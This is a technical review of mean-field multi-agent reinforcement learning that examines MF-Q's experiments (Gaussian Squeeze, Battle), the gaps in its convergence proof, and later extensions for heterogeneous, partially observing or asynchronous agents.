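Noise also hides the effect of an agent's own choice. Suppose 500 agents all favour action 1 and explore with ε = 0.1, so their total averages 675. If one agent switches from 1 to 0, the reward rises by about 1.25. The others' exploration typically moves the total by about 31 per round, which changes the reward by roughly 39. These swings are about thirty times larger than the gain from switching, so an independent learner would need thousands of trials to detect that gain.

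Giving the network the mean action as an input removes most of this noise. If the mean covers the whole population, it determines the exact total of the other agents' numbers, and adding the agent's own number gives x, so the reward is a fixed function of the network's inputs. G is nonlinear in x, so it does not split into the pairwise terms used in the MF-Q derivation, but it depends only on how many agents pick each number. The Gaussian Squeeze is therefore a favourable test for MF-Q, as the Ising game was.

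The reason a central critic fails is less obvious, because its inputs also determine the total exactly. With 500 agents and one-hot actions, it receives 5,000 numbers, while the mean action has only 10. The central critic has to learn, from samples, that only the sum matters and that every agent counts equally. Yang and colleagues say that MAAC could not handle the "non-aggregated noises" of exploration, which is a fair description of the problem. Comparing MAAC with MF-AC supports their explanation, because both methods gave each agent its own actor and used the same learning rates.

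Later work has measured this kind of noise directly. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, study policy-gradient methods, which adjust each agent's policy according to the reward that follows its actions. When all agents share a reward, the variance of an agent's learning signal is roughly

(variance from its own exploration) + (N − 1) × (variance from each other agent)

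In a one-step congestion game, the measured variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. Yang and Liu then trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers, and compared their method with MAPPO, which has a central value function, and IPPO, which has a separate one for each agent. With two agents, MAPPO and IPPO both matched Yang and Liu's method. With ten, MAPPO scored −29.4 and IPPO −28.7, while Yang and Liu's method scored −9.7 (closer to zero is better). So the central value function did not keep MAPPO from falling behind, even with far fewer agents than Yang and colleagues used.

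This kind of noise exists only where the reward varies, however. A thousand agents playing the Gaussian Squeeze at random all receive practically zero in every round, so a critic faces no noise but also gets no signal. The flat reward is the obstacle far from the target, and exploration noise is the obstacle closer in. Yang and colleagues' experiment mixes the two. They could have separated these obstacles by giving 500 agents a target of 2,000 instead of 400. Random play would then fall where the reward is about 470 out of a possible 2,005, and the methods would differ mainly in how they cope with noise.

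### Replications and other remedies

In *Factorized Q-Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), who include some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with 100 and 500 agents. They added a second target, a term centred on 0, which creates a small extra peak worth about 48 near a total of 83. The independent learners did well with 100 agents, which Zhou and colleagues again attribute to random choices adding up to about 450, but failed with 500. MAAC went from among the best methods with 100 agents to among the worst with 500, while MF-Q went from the worst to almost the best.

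MF-Q's poor result with 100 agents is odd, because Yang and colleagues found that every method did well there, and the new peak barely changes the reward near 450. The cause was probably a difference in implementation or training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that averages become more accurate as the population grows, by the law of large numbers, but that doesn't fit this game, in which the mean action gives the exact total at any population size. Their own method, which learns a separate term for each pair of agents, was the only one near the top in both cases.

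Colby and colleagues had already trained 1,000 and 2,000 agents on a version of the game, using neither neural networks nor a mean action. They gave each agent a small table with one value per action and changed the reward. A difference reward gives an agent the actual G minus what G would have been if a default action had replaced its own, which removes most of the noise caused by other agents. Under a second scheme, CLEAN, all agents take their best-known action, and each privately calculates the reward an exploratory action would have produced. Both schemes require knowing the formula for G and every agent's action. A third scheme approximates CLEAN from an agent's own action and the announced value of G. With 1,000 agents and 15 actions each, it reached 94 percent of exact CLEAN's performance and clearly beat both difference rewards and the plain shared reward. With 10 actions, it reached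 only 75 percent and did worse than difference rewards.

Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with any of these schemes. Their four baselines all learned from the plain shared reward, which was already known to be a weak signal in this game. The result shows that using the mean action is one way to make 1,000 agents learn, and it is convenient because the agents don't need to know the reward formula.

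### A shared payoff and equilibrium

When all agents share one payoff, their interests never conflict. If the total is above 445, any agent that picked more than 0 gains by picking a lower number, and if it is below 445, any agent that picked less than 9 gains by picking a higher one. A deterministic set of choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if the total is exactly 445, which is also the best outcome for everyone. The agents' problem is to coordinate on this total, and the reward directly measures how well they do so.

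Exploitability would be a misleading measure here. When 1,000 agents play at random, one agent can change the total by at most 9, which leaves the reward at zero to more than 170 decimal places. Exploitability is therefore practically zero, as in an exact equilibrium, even though the agents earn almost none of the maximum reward of 423. The game also avoids the hard cases for MF-Q's convergence proof, because the agents share one reward and so all get their highest payoff at the same total.

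### Where MF-Q stands on later versions

Later researchers kept the game's name but changed much of the rest. *QTRAN* (2019) uses a ten-agent version with several targets to test methods for small teams, because raising one agent's number can help or hurt depending on what the others choose. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds states, changes the reward, and tests 8 and 50 agents. Its method, which learns from a sample of the population, beat the mean-field value iteration benchmark, but 50 agents is well below the size at which Yang and colleagues' baselines failed.

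The largest recent test, by Li and colleagues, has up to 10,000 agents, continuous actions and 50 steps per game. Each method learns offline, training only on recorded games played by MF-Q policies. The scores below are for 1,000 agents, with 0 for random play and 100 for the expert policy.

| Method | Expert recordings | Half-trained recordings | Expert and random mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF-Diffuser (Li and colleagues' method) | 86.3 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
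| MF-CDMs-RL (a related mean-field method) | 87.1 | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| Oryx (a sequence model) | 84.8 | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| MF-Q, offline version | 78.4 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| Independent Diffuser (plans for each agent separately) | 55.8 | 46.3 | 36.7 |

MF-Q ranks fourth of the ten methods in each column, behind two newer mean-field methods and a sequence model that Li and colleagues adapted with a mean-field critic. It still scores well above planning for each agent separately. The mean action is not enough by itself for a high score, though. Li and colleagues also added it to two other offline methods, OMAR and MA-TD3+BC, which scored only 55 and 59 on the expert recordings.

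MF-Diffuser's exploitability was below 0.02 with 10,000 agents. Exploitability here is the most a single agent could gain by switching policies, divided by the largest possible return. A low score is weak evidence of a good policy in a game with a shared reward, because one agent in 10,000 has little influence on the total whatever the others do.

Yang and Liu tested up to 1,500 agents on job scheduling and on setting the output of power generators, where MAPPO and IPPO did not converge. Their method takes an efficient target state from an engineering model and tells each agent whether its action moved the system towards that state. The equivalent in the Gaussian Squeeze would be to give the agents a target total of 445, which would show them which way to move even at a total of 4,500. Yang and Liu left MF-Q out of the comparison because it assumes identical agents, and theirs differ.

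## The battle game: two armies of 64, and what the convergence proof assumes

The Ising game and the Gaussian Squeeze each last a single round, and their agents have no enemies. Yang and colleagues' third experiment adds enemies and multiple rounds, so agents must plan ahead. It uses Battle, a game in which two armies of 64 soldiers fight on a grid. Battle comes from MAgent, a software platform for games with hundreds of agents. The example in the published code uses a 40-by-40 grid.

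### Rules and rewards

At each step, every soldier moves, attacks or does nothing. Li and colleagues, who use the same game, list 21 actions: one for doing nothing, 12 for moving to a nearby square and 8 for attacking a surrounding square. A soldier sees only a 13 by 13 window around itself. It starts with 10 health points, loses 2 for every hit and recovers 0.1 per step. A lone attacker therefore needs six hits to kill an enemy, while five soldiers attacking together can kill it in one step.

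Yang and colleagues kept the platform's default rewards, which go to individual soldiers.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | +5 |
| Hitting an enemy | +0.2 |
| Moving | −0.005 |
| Attacking an empty square | −0.1 |
| Being hit or killed | −0.1 |

These rewards don't add up to zero. The reward for a kill is 50 times the penalty for being killed, so two armies that wipe each other out both earn far more than two armies that never meet. Maximising reward is therefore not quite the same as trying to win, and it makes sense that Yang and colleagues report win rates and total rewards separately.

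The mean action is also a cruder summary here than in the first two games, because an attack action specifies a direction, not a target. If four soldiers attack one enemy from the left, right, top and bottom, their mean action gives a quarter to each of four attack directions. Four soldiers attacking four different enemies in those directions produce the same mean action. A fifth hit kills the enemy in the first case but kills nobody in the second, and a soldier can only tell the two cases apart from what it sees in its window.

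### Results

Yang and colleagues trained armies with MF-Q, MF-AC, independent Q-learning and an actor-critic without a mean action. Each method trained through 2,000 rounds of self-play, in which an army fights a copy of itself. The trained armies then fought each other for another 2,000 rounds.

MF-Q had a much higher win rate and total reward than the other methods. Independent Q-learning was second, far ahead of both actor-critic methods, including MF-AC. Yang and colleagues give the win rates only as bars in a chart. They say the ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents, but they left out those plots.

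MF-Q and independent Q-learning had almost identical settings, including an exploration rate that fell steadily from 1 to 0.05 during training. The main difference was that MF-Q used the mean action, so the comparison is good evidence that the mean action helped.

MF-AC's poor result shows that the mean action isn't enough on its own. Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result but didn't test them. Q-learning trains on shuffled old experience, which may make learning more stable. It also tends to overestimate values, which may help an agent find a best response while the other agents are still changing. A third possible reason is that MF-AC soldiers fight without the mean action, because only the critic uses it, and only during training.

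Yang and colleagues left out MADDPG and MAAC, the few-agent methods with a central critic. They argued that such a critic can't handle the changing number of agents as soldiers die, and noted that MAAC had failed with hundreds of agents in the Gaussian Squeeze. The first reason is not very convincing, because a critic can receive a blank entry for a dead soldier. A central critic can also work at this scale. In *SCoUT*, Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) trained one on battles of up to 100 against 100 by having it predict a value for each of a few groups of soldiers instead of for each soldier. The omission matters most in the smallest battles, where few-agent methods should be at their best and a comparison would have shown whether the mean action hurts performance when it isn't needed.

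### What a win rate measures

The win rates compare MF-Q only with three other methods, which had the same amount of self-play and had not trained against MF-Q. Yang and colleagues didn't compute exploitability, so the results rank the four methods but don't measure how close any of them came to an equilibrium.

Littman's test of his soccer players would also work in Battle. An experimenter could freeze MF-Q's army and train a new army against it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a new army that wins 80 percent of its battles and loses the rest has an average payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because the two sides are symmetric, the exploitability of MF-Q's army would then be at least 0.6 out of a possible 1. If the new army failed to win, that would be weaker evidence, since its training might have gone badly.

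This test treats each army as one player, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium lets only one agent change its policy at a time, so the test and the definition can give very different answers. Suppose both armies hold their lines and attack only enemies who come within reach. A soldier who charges alone lands a hit or two and dies, so no soldier gains much by changing its behaviour, and the 128 agents are close to a Nash equilibrium. But an army that charged together might still win easily.

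Li and colleagues did estimate exploitability in Battle, for their own method, MF-Diffuser. They trained deviating policies with three different algorithms and took the largest gain, which gives a lower bound on the true value. They report a score below 0.05 with 10,000 agents, calculated for each team separately. This is much less impressive than it looks, because they divide the gain by

R · H / (1 − γ)

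where R is the largest reward in one step and H is the number of steps, 100 in Battle. An agent's discounted return can't exceed R/(1 − γ), which is a hundredth of that. If they used the formula as printed, practically any policy would score below 0.05, including one that did nothing.

Win rates also depend on how long the agents have trained. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing teams, all six learning methods lost to the scripted opponents after 40 million game steps, by 1.7 to 12.5 points per game. After up to 250 million steps, all six ranked above every scripted opponent in a tournament of 7,200 games. The winner, an independent learner with a memory, won 579 of its 600 games against the same scripts. Yang and colleagues compared their methods at a single training length, so a slower learner could have overtaken MF-Q with more training.

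Vora and colleagues report a more extreme case. Their armies fought one fixed opponent that had already trained with independent Q-learning. New armies that trained with independent Q-learning for 4 million steps won none of their evaluation games at any size from 20 against 20 to 100 against 100. Since both sides used the same kind of algorithm, the losses are stronger evidence about the new armies' training than about independent Q-learning.

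Vora and colleagues count a win for the army with more soldiers alive when the game ends, after at most 200 steps. A method can do well on this measure by keeping slightly more soldiers alive than its opponent. One of their baselines, ExpoComm-Static, won 65 percent of its battles at 100 against 100 but killed only 36 percent of the enemy on average.

### What the theorem requires

Yang and colleagues' case that MF-Q reaches an equilibrium therefore rests on a theorem and not on the battle. For a game with finitely many states, they state that the Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions:

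1. Agents try every action in every state infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
2. Each agent keeps exploring forever but becomes greedy in the limit, which means that it ends up always taking its highest-valued action. For the Boltzmann rule, the temperature must fall to zero.
3. As in Hu and Wellman's proof for Nash Q-learning, every stage game that arises during training has a Nash equilibrium that is either a global optimum (the best outcome for all agents at once) or a saddle point (where no agent loses when the others deviate).

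The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace, as in ordinary Q-learning.

Battle is far from meeting the first assumption. There are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to place two armies of 64 on 1,600 squares, even before counting health points, and 2,000 rounds of training can visit only a tiny fraction of them. A neural network compensates by generalising from the situations it was trained on, but the theorem covers Q-values stored in a table. The second assumption didn't hold exactly either, since the exploration rate stopped falling at 0.05.

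The third assumption is a problem in principle, because Battle mixes conflict with cooperation. Conflict rules out a global optimum, where all soldiers would get their highest payoffs together, because a soldier does best by killing its enemies and they do best by killing it. Even two allies can want the same kill, and only one of them can get the reward of 5. A saddle point is ruled out by cooperation, because there a soldier can't be made worse off by someone else's deviation. If two allies are attacking an enemy that threatens one of them and the other wanders off, the enemy survives and the soldier left behind is worse off.

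Yang and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong, but reply that it appears unnecessary for convergence in practice, and that Hu and Wellman found the same with Nash Q-learning. This reply is only partly persuasive. Hu and Wellman knew the equilibria of their two-player games, so they could check what their agents had learned, and even then learning sometimes failed to converge. Nobody knows the equilibria of Battle. A learning curve that levels off there shows that the agents have stopped improving against each other, but they may not have reached an equilibrium.

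### Soft policies and greedy policies

There is also a problem inside the proof. It starts by splitting the error in each update target into two parts:

r + γ v(s′) − Q\* = [ r + γ Nash(s′) − Q\* ] + γ [ v(s′) − Nash(s′) ]

Q\* is the equilibrium value the agent should learn, and v(s′) and Nash(s′) are the next-state values that MF-Q and Nash Q-learning use. The first bracket is the error Nash Q-learning would make, which Hu and Wellman had already shown shrinks on average. The second bracket is the error added by not solving the stage game. The proof works only if this added error goes to zero.

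Yang and colleagues give two reasons why it should. One is that under the third assumption, all the equilibria in question are worth the same to each agent. For saddle points, this follows from comparing any two, A and B. If one agent plays its part of B while the others play their parts of A, the agent does no better than at A, because it alone has deviated from A. It does no worse than at B, because only the others have deviated from B. So A is worth at least as much to the agent as B. The same argument with A and B swapped shows the reverse, so the two are worth the same.

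The other reason is that the agents settle on a single pattern of behaviour as they respond again and again to the latest mean action. If every pass brings any two starting points closer together, the process has exactly one resting point and always reaches it. Mathematicians call such a process a contraction. Yang and colleagues' appendix proves the contraction for agents with two actions, provided that

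T > K / 2

where T is the Boltzmann temperature and K is the largest rate at which a Q-value can change with the actions. The reasoning is that the gap between the values of two actions changes at a rate of at most 2K, and the Boltzmann rule turns a change in this gap into a change in probability at a rate of at most 1/(4T). Multiplying the two gives K/(2T), which has to be below 1.

The proposition in the main text requires a "sufficiently low temperature β", while the appendix concludes that the temperature must be sufficiently large. These agree if β means 1/T, as it does in the policy formula. The algebra also has a slip. It varies an agent's own action and holds the mean action fixed, although the mean action is what changes from one pass to the next. If K measures the response to the mean action instead, the same steps lead to the same condition.

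The conflict with the second assumption is harder to fix. The contraction requires a soft policy, with the temperature T above K/2, but T goes to zero in the greedy limit. Unless K is zero, meaning that an agent's neighbours don't affect its values, T eventually falls below K/2 and the contraction argument no longer applies.

The Ising game with λ = 1 shows what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. The value of pointing up rises from −2 to 2 as the share of neighbours pointing up goes from 0 to 1, so K is 4 and the condition is T > 2. The table shows the process when each agent responds to its neighbours' average probabilities instead of their sampled actions, and all agents have the same chance of pointing up.

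| Temperature | Contraction guaranteed? | Resting points (chance of up) | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 0 |
| 2.5 | Yes | 50% | 0 |
| 1.2 | No | 5%, 50%, 95% | 1.65, 0, 1.65 |
| 0.5 | No | nearly 0%, 50%, nearly 100% | 2.00, 0, 2.00 |

Above T = 2 the process has only one resting point, where every agent points either way with equal probability and earns 0 on average. This is the wrong outcome, because agents who all point the same way earn 2 each. In a longer game with this as its last stage, MF-Q would pass back a value of 0 to the earlier states, and the second bracket of the error would stay at −2γ. At low temperatures the process can reach the right value, but there is more than one resting point, and where the process ends depends on where it began. It may also never settle, as when the checkerboard pattern flips endlessly.

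So the published argument doesn't prove the theorem, although the conclusion may still be true in many games. The contraction is only a sufficient condition, and agents can reach a good equilibrium without it. They probably would in the Ising game if most of them started out pointing the same way. Keeping the temperature fixed above K/2 would preserve the contraction, but the proof would then cover a softened equilibrium in which agents often take inferior actions. A proof without the contraction would need some other reason why the agents settle.

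A longer version of the paper adds a second theorem, for Q-functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, and it has the same problem. Yang and colleagues require K/(2T) to stay below some constant, but they also keep the assumption that T falls to zero, which makes K/(2T) grow without limit. They don't discuss this conflict. The theorem also doesn't cover the battle experiment, because a neural network is not a weighted sum of fixed features.

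The settings in the battle experiment also violated the condition. The actor-critic methods chose actions at a fixed temperature of 0.1, where the condition would require K to be below 0.2. With K that small, the neighbours' behaviour could change a soldier's Q-values by only about 0.2, in a game where a kill earns a reward of 5.

Li and colleagues obtain a contraction from Lasry–Lions monotonicity, a property of the game, rather than from the temperature. Monotonicity means roughly that a state becomes less rewarding as more agents crowd into it. They acknowledge that Battle as a whole violates this condition, so their proof of convergence to a unique equilibrium applies only within each team.

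### MF-Q in battles since 2025

Later researchers have mostly used MF-Q as a baseline to beat. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison on MAgent and again finds that MF-Q does better than independent Q-learning. But MF-Q lost to Attention-MFQ, which gives some neighbours more weight than others, and to the paper's own method, CMFQ, which weights neighbours by their estimated causal influence. CMFQ's results approach MF-Q's when an adjustable constant in CMFQ is large, which suggests that CMFQ's gain over MF-Q comes from the unequal weights.

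Li and colleagues give the most detailed recent numbers, using the same kind of offline test as in their version of the Gaussian Squeeze. The table shows scores in Battle with 1,000 agents, again scaled so that random play is 0 and the expert policy is 100.

| Method | Expert recordings | Half-trained recordings | Full training history | Expert and random mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-Diffuser | 84.2 | 75.8 | 71.3 | 67.5 |
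| MF-CDMs-RL | 78.6 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 58.9 |
| Oryx | 76.3 | 65.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| MF-Q, offline version | 72.3 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| Independent Diffuser | 61.4 | 49.8 | 44.1 | 39.5 |

MF-Q is again fourth of ten, behind the same three methods as in the Gaussian Squeeze. It trails the leader by about 12 points on expert recordings and 17 on the mixed ones, so it falls further behind when the data are poor. MF-Diffuser itself depends heavily on modelling the population. When Li and colleagues removed the part of its network that lets agents influence one another, its score on half-trained recordings fell from 75.8 to 53.1, below MF-Q's.

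These scores measure how well each method learns from a fixed set of recordings, so they don't show that MF-Q is weak at training an army from scratch, which is the problem Yang and colleagues set. The expert policy that produced the recordings and defines a score of 100 is itself a fully trained MF-Q policy. None of the ten methods matched it in Battle, and the offline version of MF-Q recovered about 72 percent of the expert's advantage over random play.

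MF-Q did hold up well as the population grew. With 10,000 agents it scored 73.5 on expert recordings, slightly more than with 1,000. OMAR, which also had a mean action, fell from 66.8 to 21.8. (They describe the grid as 45 by 45, which has only 2,025 squares, so the largest battles must have taken place on a bigger map.)

Vora and colleagues cite MF-Q but didn't test it. Their method, in which soldiers learn when to send messages and to whom, won every evaluation game at all four sizes and killed at least 95 percent of the enemy on average. Without a test of MF-Q on the same maps against the same opponent, these results can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' win rates.

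## Agents who differ or who do not act at the same time

MF-Q suits games in which it doesn't matter which neighbour took which action and every neighbour acts at every step. Many populations break one or both conditions. In traffic, for example, a lorry adds more to a jam than a car does, and most drivers on a road chose their route before the newest driver joined.

In the smallest example of unequal neighbours, an agent has one strong neighbour and one weak one. The agent points up or down, and earns 3 for matching the strong neighbour and 1 for matching the weak one.

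| Strong neighbour | Weak neighbour | Mean action (up, down) | Reward for up | Reward for down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| up | down | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| down | up | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3 |
| down | down | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |

In the two middle rows, the best choice differs but the mean action is the same. An agent that can tell the neighbours apart copies the strong one and earns 3. If the two rows are equally common, an agent that sees only the mean action averages 2 whatever it does. More training or a bigger network doesn't help, because the agent can't distinguish the two situations.

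The mean action still helps. If all four rows are equally common, an agent with a full view averages 3.5, an agent with the mean action averages 3, and an independent learner averages 2.

### One average for each type

*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* sorts an agent's neighbours into types and gives the agent one mean action per type. If the two types are strong and weak, the agent sees the mean actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second row and the reverse in the third, so it can earn 3 in both.

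The paper bounds the error of this approximation by ½Lε, where ε is the average distance between a neighbour's action and the mean for its type, and L limits how fast the slope of the Q-function can change. More types generally mean a smaller ε, and with one type per agent the method recovers the exact Q-function. The paper's conclusion that extra types carry no risk of overfitting and only require more computation is true of the bound but doubtful in practice. Splitting ten neighbours with five actions each into two types of five raises the number of possible summaries from 1,001 to 15,876, and splitting them into ten types of one restores the full set of joint actions that averaging was meant to avoid.

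The paper also proves convergence to within a bounded distance of the Nash Q-values. The proof uses one step from the MF-Q proof, so it has the same conflict between soft and greedy policies.

The main experiment put four teams of 72 soldiers on one map. Each team earned slightly more for killing its favoured opponents. After 2,000 training games against copies of themselves, the teams met in 1,000 games of up to 500 steps, and the team with the most survivors won. The team trained with the multi-type method won 60 percent of these games against teams trained with MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. Four equal teams would average 25 percent each. Each method always played the same team, and the teams' rewards differed a little, so some of the advantage may come from the team rather than the method.

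When the types are unknown in advance, the method groups agents by their recent actions using K-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups. In a predator-prey game, this did better than using a single mean action. But it would not help with the strong and weak neighbours if both point up half the time, because their actions would look alike even though they affect the agent's reward differently.

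*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests that a separate average for each type of agent could also help in mean-field control, the cooperative version of a mean-field game.

### Weighted averages and partial views

Attention lets the agent learn how much each neighbour matters. A network gives every neighbour a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the neighbours' actions. In the example, weights of 0.75 for the strong neighbour and 0.25 for the weak one give the exact rewards. When the strong neighbour points up and the weak one points down, the weighted share pointing up is 0.75, and four times that is 3, the true reward for up. The network can find these weights only if something it observes about a neighbour, such as its size or position, indicates its strength.

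*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) uses attention to select the important neighbours and averages only their actions. In the example, this would keep the strong neighbour and drop the weak one. The agent would then always choose correctly but misjudge its reward by 0.5 each time. Attention-MFQ, which beat MF-Q in the battles in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also uses attention weights.

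Sometimes an agent cannot see all its neighbours. *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exact mean action with a probability distribution over its possible values. In one version, an agent sees everyone within a fixed distance, and in the other, the chance of seeing someone depends on distance. In the first, the agent counts the visible actions and uses the counts to form a Dirichlet distribution over the possible shares of agents taking each action. It then draws 100 samples and averages them.

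Suppose an agent starts with no preference between up and down, then sees three neighbours pointing up and one pointing down. The distribution centres on a share of 0.67 for up, with a typical error of 0.18. If the agent instead sees 75 up and 25 down, the centre is 0.75 and the typical error 0.04. The method thus pulls the estimate towards an even split when the agent has seen little. The summary has no more entries than an ordinary mean action, and the method beat several baselines in three MAgent games.

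It does assume that visible agents resemble hidden ones. A soldier at the front of a battle mostly sees soldiers who are attacking, and counting more of them will not help it estimate what soldiers at the rear are doing.

Remembering past observations can help agents, but it makes the population harder to model. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) points out that an exact calculation must then track how agents are distributed over histories, not only over states. With ten possible observations per step, there are 100,000 histories of length five.

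### When only some agents act

All of these methods still average actions, which is a problem when most agents are idle. Shan Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, gives traffic networks, cloud schedulers and markets for radio spectrum as examples. An agent that is waiting or in transit has no current action to average. Using its last action instead introduces an error that doesn't shrink as the population grows, and stops agents from responding to each other's current policies.

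A designer could still define a mean action in such cases by counting "idle" as an action, much as Battle has an action for doing nothing, but it would carry little information. If 100 agents choose among five resources one at a time, the mean action at each step is 99 percent idle. The agent that chooses last needs to know how crowded each resource already is, and the mean action does not include that.

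Shan Yang therefore replaces the mean action with the population distribution μ, the share of agents at each observation. An observation here is something like a position, an assigned task or a place in a queue, and an agent has one whether or not it acts. If B of the N agents act at a step, the distribution changes according to

μ′(o) = Σ μ(o′) [ (B/N) · (chance that an active agent moves from o′ to o) + (1 − B/N) · (chance that an idle agent does) ]

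with the sum running over the current observations o′. Suppose all 100 agents are at one resource, 20 of them act, each active agent leaves with probability one half, and idle agents stay put. The share at that resource falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same formula covers one agent acting at a time (B = 1) and everybody acting at once (B = N).

This does not solve the problem of strong and weak neighbours unless the observation includes strength. Agents must be interchangeable and must observe μ exactly. Shan Yang leaves agents of different types and partial observation to future work.

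### What the theory delivers

The paper reports that there is exactly one equilibrium for any batch size B, that its exploitability in a game with N agents is at most C/√N, and that a policy-gradient algorithm called TMF-PG converges to it. Exploitability here is the most any one agent can gain by deviating, with no scaling. The main assumptions are that rewards and movements change smoothly with μ, that acting tends to even out differences between agents, and that crowding makes a place less valuable.

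The proof that there is only one equilibrium does not work. It assumes that the crowding effect exceeds a certain threshold, then derives a contradiction from the moment when the populations of two different equilibria are furthest apart. But it never uses the fact that both populations start out the same, so it would also rule out two equilibria with different starting populations, which exist by the paper's own existence proof. So no game in which the population can start in more than one way meets the threshold.

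The convergence proof takes a different route, which could also establish that the equilibrium is unique. It needs repeated rounds of learning to bring any two populations closer together, and Shan Yang writes that this holds when N is large. If idle agents stay where they are, however, N and B cancel out of the condition, which becomes

(number of actions) × L < 1 − c

where L is how strongly the best policy reacts to a change in the population, and c, a number below 1, bounds how much of a difference between two populations survives when everyone acts. With five actions, L must be below 0.2 even if c is 0. The policies must therefore be soft, which is the same difficulty as in the MF-Q proof.

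The C/√N bound has a similar weakness when few agents act at a time. For 1,000 agents at five places, with B = 1, c = 0.5 and idle agents staying put, the proof limits the gap between the predicted and actual populations to about 158, but the gap is a sum of differences between shares and can never exceed 2. In simulations the gap was tiny and shrank as N grew, which suggests that the proof is too loose rather than that the claim is false.

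### Resources and queues

The first experiment is the game with 100 agents and five resources. The reward for choosing a resource is its value (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5) minus the square of the share of agents on it, and agents can't change their choice. Shan Yang compared TMF-PG with a myopic policy that picks the resource with the highest reward at the moment of choosing.

| Agents choosing at once | TMF-PG, average reward | Myopic policy, average reward |
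|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 1.109 and 1.158 | 1.107 |
| 100 | between 1.109 and 1.158 | 0.500 |

TMF-PG stayed in that range for all seven batch sizes tested. The myopic policy does nearly as well when agents choose one at a time, because each agent can see which resources are crowded and avoid them. When all choose together, every myopic agent goes to the best resource and earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

At equilibrium, 62.5 percent of agents take the best resource and 37.5 percent the second best. Both then give a reward of 1.109, and nobody gains by moving, since the third gives at most 1. The highest possible average reward is about 1.171, with roughly 45, 35 and 20 percent of agents on the top three resources. Near that split, an agent on the third resource gets about 0.96 and could get about 1.29 by switching to the first. TMF-PG scored 1.158, which is too far above 1.109 to be an equilibrium.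 It probably kept sending some agents to poorer resources because its policy was still partly random, which happened to raise the average reward. The experiment shows that performance barely depends on batch size, but not that the agents reached equilibrium.

In the second experiment, agents repeatedly join one of five queues and are unavailable until served. The most rewarding server has room for only three of the 50 agents, and once a queue exceeds its capacity, service slows to a fifth of its normal speed. With 50 agents, TMF-PG earned 8.29 per agent and the myopic policy earned 6.38. With 100 agents the scores were 4.59 and 3.80, and with 150 TMF-PG's advantage fell to 10 percent. Reward per agent fell mostly because more agents were sharing the servers, since TMF-PG's total reward rose slightly between 50 and 100 agents, from about 415 to 459. Planning ahead also helped more in short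 games, with an advantage of 45 percent over 30 steps and 14 percent over 120.

Shan Yang compares the method only with the myopic policy, explaining that existing mean-field methods need all agents to act at once. But all agents do act at once in the first game when B = 100, so Yang could have compared the method with MF-Q in that case.

### Learning which features to keep

The population distribution has one entry per observation, so its length does not depend on the number of agents, but it can still be very large. In *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) train a network to find a shorter summary. They test it on a routing game in which each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations, passing through one of four nodes in a first layer and one of four in a second. There are 25 journeys and 16 routes for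 each, so the full distribution over journeys and routes has 400 entries. But travel times depend only on how busy each of the 56 roads is, so 56 numbers are enough to determine them.

A simple average loses some of these loads. MF-Q's mean action would record the share of agents taking each of the 16 routes through the middle, which gives the traffic between the two layers but not the traffic on the other 40 roads. Suppose half the agents start at each of two origins, and half pass through each of two first-layer nodes. If all the agents from each origin go through one node, two roads carry half the agents each. If both groups split evenly between the nodes, four roads carry a quarter each. The mean action is the same in both cases. Adding the share of agents at each origin does not help, because those shares are the same too.

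Makkar and colleagues' solution is to change the order of operations. Their network converts each sampled agent's journey and route into a list of features first, and then averages the features:

summary = (1/K) Σ f(journey, route)

with the sum running over K sampled agents. If f learns to mark the three roads that an agent uses, the average is the load on every road.

They compared six models that predict an agent's reward, each given different information about the population. They then solved the game each model implied and measured the exploitability of the resulting policy under the true rewards. Exploitability here is the average gain from a best response with the population held fixed. With 200,000 rows of data and 1,024 sampled agents per row, the models given the true road loads did best on both reward prediction and exploitability, followed by the learned summary, the raw average,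 and a model with no information about the population.

The model that received all 400 entries had the most complete information, but it did worse on average than the learned summary. This is partly because Makkar and colleagues gave the models nearly equal numbers of parameters, which left the one with 400 inputs only 20 units in each hidden layer. It had to represent the traffic on 56 roads with 20 numbers, while the learned summary's network had layers of 64 units. Makkar and colleagues acknowledge that a different network or more training could change this result.

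Performance improved with the amount of data and with the number of sampled agents, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. With one sampled agent, the learned summary had no advantage over the raw average, because there was nothing to average. The experiments didn't vary the number of states, which also doesn't appear explicitly in the theoretical bound on exploitability. One part of that bound shrinks as 1/√K, and another shrinks as the amount of data grows. The number of states could still matter indirectly, since a larger game may need a larger class of models and data that cover more situations.

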